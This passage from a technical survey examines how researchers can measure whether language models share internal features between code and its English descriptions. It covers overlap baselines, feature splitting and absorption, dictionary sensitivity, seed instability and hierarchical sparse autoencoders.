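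Wilam tested neuron removal only for Python in Qwen. Removing the construct-specific neurons clearly had the expected effect for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, but for `break` it had less effect than removing random neurons.

This method would need a change before it could be used on prose. Subtracting $B$ removes neurons that respond to the bare keyword, but it could also remove a neuron that responds to the idea of a loop in both code and comments, which is what a study of code and prose would look for. To avoid this, the comments in the keyword prompts would have to use the word in an unrelated sense, as in "wait for the user".

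Other studies locate shared processing elsewhere again:

| Study | Model | What the researchers looked for | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Neurons specific to a construct | Layers 17–19 |
| Wilam | DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B | Neurons specific to a construct | Layers 6–7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Similar vectors for one function in several languages, with little detail about syntax | Layers 8–15 |
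| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The same | Layers 31–43 |
| Kargaran and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Snippets whose closest match in another language is their own translation | Rising through most of the model, to about 90% near the end |

The last row may look different partly because translations in that dataset use the same variable names and usually the same comments, which makes them easy to match. Even without that problem, the measures differ too much to identify a single "shared" part of the model, so a comparison between code and prose should cover every layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the middle layer, so they could have missed shared features at other layers.

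### Counting shared features

Dictionaries offer a more direct measure, the same overlap that de Varda and colleagues calculated for neurons. For features, it is the number active in both texts divided by the number active in either:

$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose 60 features are active on a function and 50 on its English description, and 22 of these are the same. Then $60+50-22=88$ features are active in total, and the overlap is $22/88 = 0.25$. (Wilam's measure, which divides by the smaller set, would give $22/50 = 0.44$ for the same texts.)

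An overlap of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a baseline, the overlap between unrelated code and prose. If the function shares 20 features with the description of a different function, also with 50 active features, the baseline is $20/90 = 0.22$, and nearly all of the 0.25 comes from features that respond to software in general. If it shares only 8, the baseline is $8/102 = 0.08$, and the match in meaning accounts for most of the 0.25. The baseline has to be measured on real texts rather than randomly chosen features, because some features are active on almost any text.

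*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, provides a good template for measuring how much code and prose share. The researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. They calculated how much these sets of features overlapped at each layer, both for translations and for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems.

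The pattern may not hold for every model and dictionary. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, which analysed Gemma 2 2B in five languages, reports that shared features dominate the early layers, while the middle layers contain a mixture. As a reference point for the size of the effect, Karne (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.39 between versions of the same content in different languages, scripts and wordings, against a random baseline of 0.13.

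Features can also be active in several languages without being equally important in each. Anthropic's researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three attribution graphs. To test whether the languages used the same mechanism, they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, though the researchers had to set the replacement features to about six times their usual strength. Researchers could run a similar experiment by taking features from an English description of a program and inserting them while the model writes code.

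### Length, common features and names

Length would complicate a measurement on code and prose more than one on translations, because a function is often much longer than its description. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. They thought this was probably because the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads, but they also tested whether longer texts simply accumulate spurious activations. If so, the first and last sentences of a paragraph should have similar overlaps, since their lengths are similar on average. Instead, the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs overlapped more than the first, and the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less. They take this as evidence for the fuller representation, but present it as an early result. A one-line description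 might therefore share few features with a function mainly because the model has read so little text.

Features that fire on nearly everything are another complication. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested ways of finding a program's equivalents in six other programming languages. For Java programs, 56.4% of the top six results were correct when the comparison weighted all features equally, versus 58.2% when it used raw activations. Giving rare features more weight raised the result for features to 68.1%.

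The same weighting can apply to overlap. If 15 of the 22 shared features in the example fire on almost every text about software, their weights should be near zero. With equal weights for the rest, the overlap falls from 0.25 to $7/73$, or about 0.10.

On Java, matching words got 70.3% of the top six places right, slightly more than even the best feature method. Word matching did well because the programs kept their original names in every language. Shared names could also raise the overlap between code and prose when a description mentions a function's variables.

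### Similar vectors with different features

Wu and colleagues compared vectors, while Anthropic's researchers compared sets of features. The results of these two approaches can disagree completely. Recall that a dictionary reconstructs each activation vector from its active features plus a constant vector $\mathbf{m}$. Suppose $\mathbf{m}$ has length 10, a program adds one feature with strength 2, and a sentence adds a different feature with strength 2. If all three directions are perpendicular and of length one apart from $\mathbf{m}$, the cosine similarity is

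$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+2^2} \approx 0.96$$

although the texts share no features at all. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) describes a similar danger for code, where a model may use a small part of its space for all programs, so that even unrelated ones look alike. The remedy there is to subtract the similarity of mismatched programs, as Wu and colleagues did for sentences. Yin and colleagues averaged uncorrected similarities, which is a reason for some caution about their shared layers.

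Subtracting a baseline doesn't help when a dictionary has two features with nearly the same direction, one active on code and the other on prose. The vectors are similar because the meanings match, but the overlap is zero. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes a way to detect this in human languages by matching each feature in one set to the feature in the other set with the closest direction. High similarity with low overlap suggests separate features with similar effects.

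The reverse can happen too. Suppose a function and a sentence activate the same two perpendicular features, with strengths 9 and 1 in the code but 1 and 9 in the prose. The overlap is 1, the highest possible value, but without the constant vector the cosine similarity is only

$$\frac{9\times 1+1\times 9}{9^2+1^2} \approx 0.22$$

Such a case could easily arise if the code mostly concerned memory and only slightly concerned security, while the sentence had the opposite emphasis.

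For 276 pairs of Python constructs in Qwen, Wilam compared the overlap of their neurons with the similarity of the directions that probes had learned for them. The highest correlation between the two measures was 0.645. Neurons aren't dictionary features, but the measures disagreed enough here that both are worth reporting.

### Code and prose in 2026

The tools for a direct measurement are available. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Google's *Gemma Scope* page describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. A researcher could use them to repeat Anthropic's measurement with functions and their descriptions. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a measurement for matched code and prose, but several results come close.

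The anonymous website *SAE Cross-Domain Analysis* compares average feature strengths in a four-billion-parameter Gemma model across eight subjects. Coding was the least similar to the other subjects, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.44, compared with 0.84 between geography and language. However, the texts don't match in meaning across subjects, so the low correlations may only mean that programming is an unusual topic. The coding questions also come from HumanEval and MBPP, which mix English with Python, and the analysis covers only one layer.

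*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports an even sharper separation. In three open models, the top 2% of neurons for English and the top 2% for code had overlaps between 0.0001 and 0.0015, compared with about 0.01 for two random sets of that size. The overlap is probably this far below chance because the ranking favours neurons that respond more strongly to one kind of text. Such a ranking would exclude shared neurons from the start, so the result shows that specialised neurons exist but doesn't rule out shared ones.

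The most relevant measurement uses vectors rather than features. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares 11 programming languages with English descriptions of programming problems, halfway through three models. The researchers matched the texts for length and subtracted the average vector before calculating similarities. Java shared the most tokens with the descriptions but ranked near the bottom in similarity, while Python and Ruby shared fewer and ranked high. So shared tokens can't explain which languages the models represent as closest to English.

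But the researchers paired each program with a random description, so the ranking reflects how close a language is to English in general, not how close a program is to its own description. Repeating the calculation with the correct descriptions and subtracting the result for random pairs would apply Wu and colleagues' translation test to code.

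## How dictionary training affects which features look shared

The number of features that code and prose share depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Dictionary training may produce separate features for code and prose even when the model represents a concept similarly in both. It may also merge different concepts into one feature that fires on both. The dictionary's size, sparsity setting, training data and random starting point can all affect which features look shared.

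### Splitting a broad feature into narrow ones

The smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries has one feature for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two in its place in the next larger dictionary and eleven in the largest, each for something more specific. The new features point in directions close to the original one. This is called feature splitting. All three dictionaries were trained on the same model, so the difference came from the dictionaries.

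A vulnerability feature could split by type of flaw, such as buffer overflows and SQL injection, and each new feature could still respond to both code and prose. But the original feature could instead split by kind of text, into one feature for vulnerable code and another for articles about vulnerabilities. A researcher would then find no cross-domain feature, even though the model had not changed.

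A small calculation shows why training might split a feature by kind of text. Suppose a flaw always adds a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations, together with $0.5\,\mathbf{c}$ in code or $0.5\,\mathbf{p}$ in prose, where the three directions are perpendicular and have length one. A dictionary with room for only one feature would place it close to $\mathbf{v}$, and the feature would fire on both kinds of text. With room for two, the dictionary can learn $\mathbf{v}+0.5\,\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{v}+0.5\,\mathbf{p}$ and reconstruct both cases exactly. With room for three, it could learn $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ separately, which would describe the model best. However, each text would then need two features, with a sparsity penalty of $1+0.5=1.5$ (leaving out the factor $\lambda$), whereas the penalty for a single split feature is $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx 1.12$. Training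 would therefore tend to produce the split pair even when the dictionary has room for more features. The two split features have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their connection would show up in a comparison of directions but not in a count of shared features.

The code error, unsafe code and addition features in Claude 3 Sonnet all come from the smallest dictionary. For each one, Anthropic could find the features with the closest directions in the two larger dictionaries and test them on the same code and prose. If some fired only on code and others only on prose, the original feature's breadth would be partly due to the small size of its dictionary.

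Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, detect splitting by training a classifier on the single best feature for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as a split. In one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, they found one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a lower-case "l". The same test on a mixture of flawed programs and descriptions of flaws would show whether one feature is enough or whether code and prose need one each.

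### Absorption of a general feature by a specific one

Splitting is fairly harmless if researchers know to look for it. Chanin and colleagues describe a more troublesome variant, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases of its concept because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as a buffer overflow implies a vulnerability.

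Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the model's direction for "vulnerability" and $\mathbf{b}$ its direction for "buffer overflow", perpendicular and of length one. Code with an overflow then produces $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b}$. A dictionary can reconstruct this in two ways:

- Two features, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, each fire with strength 1. The penalty is $1+1=2$.
- One feature with the direction $\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b}$ fires with strength 1. The penalty is the length of that direction, $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$.

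The reconstruction is the same, so training favours the second. Other vulnerabilities still need the general feature, so training keeps it but stops it from firing on overflows. It can do this by giving the general feature the encoder weights $\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b}$:

$$(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{v}=1 \qquad\qquad (\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{b})=1-1=0$$

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result for a penalty that counts only the features' strengths, in which case the cost falls from 2 to 1. With the penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet, which includes the length of each direction, the saving is smaller but the incentive remains. If the overflow feature absorbs a share $\delta$ of $\mathbf{v}$, the total penalty is

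$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move towards absorption in small steps. TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, but absorption still helps them because it frees one of the $K$ places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues found it in those too.

Their main experiments concern spelling. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on most tokens that start with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The direction of the "short" feature contains only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but the feature fires about five times as strongly as the general one normally would, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but removing everything except its "starts with S" component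 had no significant effect. The model therefore represented that "short" starts with "S" through the "short" feature, and a researcher who checked only the "starts with S" feature would have missed it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They think their method underestimates absorption, mainly because it counts only cases where one specific feature clearly takes over.

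Absorption could easily make a shared concept look separate. Suppose a dictionary has a specific feature for overflows in C code but none for overflows described in English. The general vulnerability feature would then fire on an English description of the flaw in `greet` but not on the function itself. It would look like a feature for prose about flaws, even though the model uses $\mathbf{v}$ for both the description and the code.

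A researcher can check for this by using the general feature's decoder direction as a probe. In the calculation above, absorption changes the general feature's encoder but leaves its decoder direction at $\mathbf{v}$, and the activations for overflow code still have a component of 1 along that direction. If the activations for flawed functions have a larger component along it than those for their repaired versions, the feature not activating on the flawed functions is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept in code.

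Absorption can also be partial. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, the specific concept appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, and the general feature fired at about two thirds of its usual strength when both were present. So a weak response to code, like the one disputed for the code error feature, might also be a sign of partial absorption.

### Features that miss matching texts

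Absorption is one reason a feature may have low sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues define as the share of matching texts on which it fires. They had a language model write the matching texts from 15 short examples per feature. They left out automatic descriptions of the feature because including them made the new texts less likely to activate it. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it, so the failures came mostly from the features and not from bad imitations.

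For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. This difference alone can noticeably lower the overlap between code and prose. Suppose a model represents a program and its description with exactly the same concepts, and each feature independently misses either text at the average rate. With a sensitivity of 0.93, the expected overlap is

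$$\frac{0.93^2}{1-0.07^2}\approx 0.87$$

and with 0.86 it is about 0.75. Real misses probably aren't independent, but a researcher who compares a small dictionary with a large one should expect a drop of roughly this kind even if the model shares everything.

The published figures may be too optimistic for features that respond to flaws in code. Tian and colleagues cut each text down to the token that activated the feature and the ten tokens on either side. They excluded features that often stopped firing on these shortened texts, as well as rare features. In the dictionaries with a million features, these two filters removed 79% of the sample. Whether a line of C overflows an array often depends on a size declared many lines earlier, so a good vulnerability feature might well stop firing on the shortened texts and be excluded.

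The method also tests features only on the kind of text in its starting examples. If all 15 examples are code, the new texts will be code too, and a high score won't show whether the feature responds to prose. A useful extension would be to ask for the same content in the other form and compare how often the feature fires on each form.

### Automatic labels and two Serbian scripts

You can't tell from a label such as "security vulnerability" which kinds of text the feature works in. Karne (2026) tested this with human languages in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Serbian has a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert text from one to the other, changing the characters while keeping everything else the same.

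Karne recorded which features fired in Gemma 3 27B at the last token of 300 sentences, with paraphrases, in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had a feature overlap of up to 0.57, depending on the layer, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.73. An English sentence and its English paraphrase averaged only 0.66, which is a more realistic upper limit than 1 for the overlap between code and prose.

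To test the labels, Karne selected features whose labels described the content of a sentence and that fired on both the English original and its Russian paraphrase. These features should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often they did not.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
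| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in the other forms but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne concludes that the labels often describe something real but don't indicate where they stop applying. This is probably because labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which tend to be in well-represented languages.

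The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne selected features that had already fired on the same sentence in English and Russian. This selection is less of a problem when comparing the two Serbian scripts. If anything, it should have favoured Cyrillic, which Russian also uses, but the features failed to fire on Cyrillic more often than on Latin script. Karne suggests that this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in the model's training text.

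The main lesson for code is that if a feature's strongest examples are all programs or all prose, even a correct label may reveal little about how the feature responds to the other. The study's figures don't carry over to code, because the study includes no code and code is far more common than Serbian in training text. A program also can't be converted into a description the way Serbian can be converted between alphabets, because a description always leaves something out.

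An equally exact test is possible within code, however. In C, `a[i]` and `*(a + i)` mean the same thing, so a program could replace one with the other throughout a file. A feature for array overflows should respond equally to both versions. How often it doesn't would be a useful baseline for how often it misses overflows described in prose.

Labels also describe when a feature fires, not what it does to the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore calculates from the weights alone which tokens a feature promotes. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though this share depends on the researchers' thresholds. The calculation needs no example texts, so it isn't biased towards code or prose as a label can be. It could show, for instance, whether a feature labelled "vulnerability" promotes English words,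 C function names or both.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights that dictionary training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

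A feature with a clear label may not reappear in another dictionary. One unmatched feature was precisely and accurately described as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. Failing to find a cross-domain feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that another training run wouldn't find one.

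In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report better agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The reliable features more often responded to phrases and groups of related meanings, while the others tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. This is mildly encouraging for features that span code and prose, since a word fragment is unlikely to explain them. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same contrast in other models and other kinds of SAE, though a broad feature can still be unstable.

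Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often divide the same region differently.

In the earlier example with $\mathbf{v}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{p}$, one run might learn $\mathbf{v}+0.5\,\mathbf{c}$ for code and $\mathbf{v}+0.5\,\mathbf{p}$ for prose. Another might learn their average, which fires on both, and add small corrections for each kind of text. The features from both runs span the same plane, but only the second run contains a cross-domain feature. A researcher should therefore repeat the search with several seeds and, if the results disagree, compare the subspaces that the features span.

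The vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a single dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, as this one was, agree with each other more than TopK dictionaries do. They also found that larger dictionaries agree less, and the Claude dictionary has eight times as many features as the one for Llama. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

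### The wrong number of active features

Researchers also choose how many features should be active at each token, either directly or through the strength of the penalty. They usually treat this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that there is a right number, and that setting it too low makes a dictionary mix up concepts that tend to occur together.

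One experiment used artificial data made from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary with 11 active features recovered the directions exactly. With only five active features, every feature became a mixture of directions. Training favoured these mixtures because their reconstruction error was 2.73, while the correct directions would have had an error of 4.88 with five active features. With 18 active features, the dictionary also made mistakes, but many of its features were still correct.

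A dictionary with too few active features can make concepts look more shared than they are, because it can mix the directions of concepts that tend to occur together. For example, security advisories often contain snippets of C, so the feature for C code might gain a component of the vulnerability direction. The feature could then fire on both code and security articles, even if the model represents C code and vulnerabilities separately. For concepts that rarely occur together, the added component is negative, so a feature for news articles could gain a negative component for code syntax and respond too weakly to programs.

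In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features were most useful for classification when about 200 were active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public dictionaries have fewer than 100 active features, even for large models. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries averaged fewer than 300, but the right number for that model is unknown.

Unfortunately, no setting improves everything. The table combines the trends from three of the studies.

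| Change to the dictionary | Absorption (Chanin and colleagues) | Sensitivity (Tian and colleagues) | Agreement between seeds (Paulo and Belrose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features in total | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| More features active per token | Falls | Rises | Falls |

A larger dictionary does worse on all three measures, although it also covers rarer concepts. Allowing more features to be active at once makes each feature more reliable within one dictionary but less likely to reappear in another.

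### Training data for the dictionary

A dictionary tends to have features for concepts that are common in its training data. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, for example, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model may still represent the others through combinations of broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

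The balance of code and prose in the dictionary's training data could affect which features look shared. If a flaw is common in the articles but rare in the programs, training may produce one feature, learned mostly from the articles, that also fires on code. With more examples in code, a large enough dictionary might learn a separate feature for the flaw in code.

Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the dictionary's training data or the model's matters more, because the two datasets were very similar. One could find out by training two dictionaries on the same model, one mostly on code and one mostly on prose. A feature that appeared in both dictionaries and fired on both kinds of text would be much better evidence of a shared concept than a feature found in only one.

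### Hierarchical dictionaries and other remedies

Splitting and absorption both arise because an ordinary dictionary is a flat list in which general and specific features compete. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, give the dictionary two levels instead. Each general feature has its own small dictionary of more specific ones. Slightly simplified, the reconstruction is

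$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\left(z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j+\mathbf{s}_j(\mathbf{x})\right)$$

where $z_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the strength and direction of general feature $j$, and $\mathbf{s}_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the contribution of the one specific feature chosen from its small dictionary. One general feature for marriage, for example, has specific features for divorce and engagement. A specific feature can fire only if its general feature does, so it can't silence the general feature as in the overflow example. But another general feature still could, so the design reduces absorption without ruling it out.

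On Gemma 2 2B, the hierarchical dictionaries showed less absorption in the spelling test than ordinary ones, and absorption increased more slowly as the dictionaries got larger. They also reconstructed the activations better. The most relevant result here comes from 1,000 English passages and their translations, for which Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features at the last token of each version. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, up from 3.1 with an ordinary dictionary, and every other language pair also shared more.

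This is modest but direct evidence that a dictionary's design can change how much sharing a researcher sees in the same model. But the comparison covers only translations, with no unrelated passages as a control, so part of the gain could come from features that fire on almost any text. The dictionaries were also trained only on Wikipedia and weren't tested on programs.

Another approach, the Matryoshka SAE, keeps the flat list but changes the training objective so that some groups of features learn broad concepts and others learn narrow ones. However, Tian and colleagues found that its sensitivity also falls as the dictionary grows.

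Pooling dictionaries trained with different random seeds can reduce the seed's effect on which features appear. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on standard tests of feature quality. Pooling may not prevent splitting or absorption, however, because the training objective encourages both in every run.

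A hierarchical dictionary trained on both code and prose would be a good way to look for a shared vulnerability concept. Ideally, one general feature would fire on both flawed programs and descriptions of flaws, and the more specific features under it would separate code from prose or one type of flaw from another. Researchers could then compare how the general feature responds to flawed functions, repaired functions and matching descriptions of each, and repeat the comparison across several seeds.
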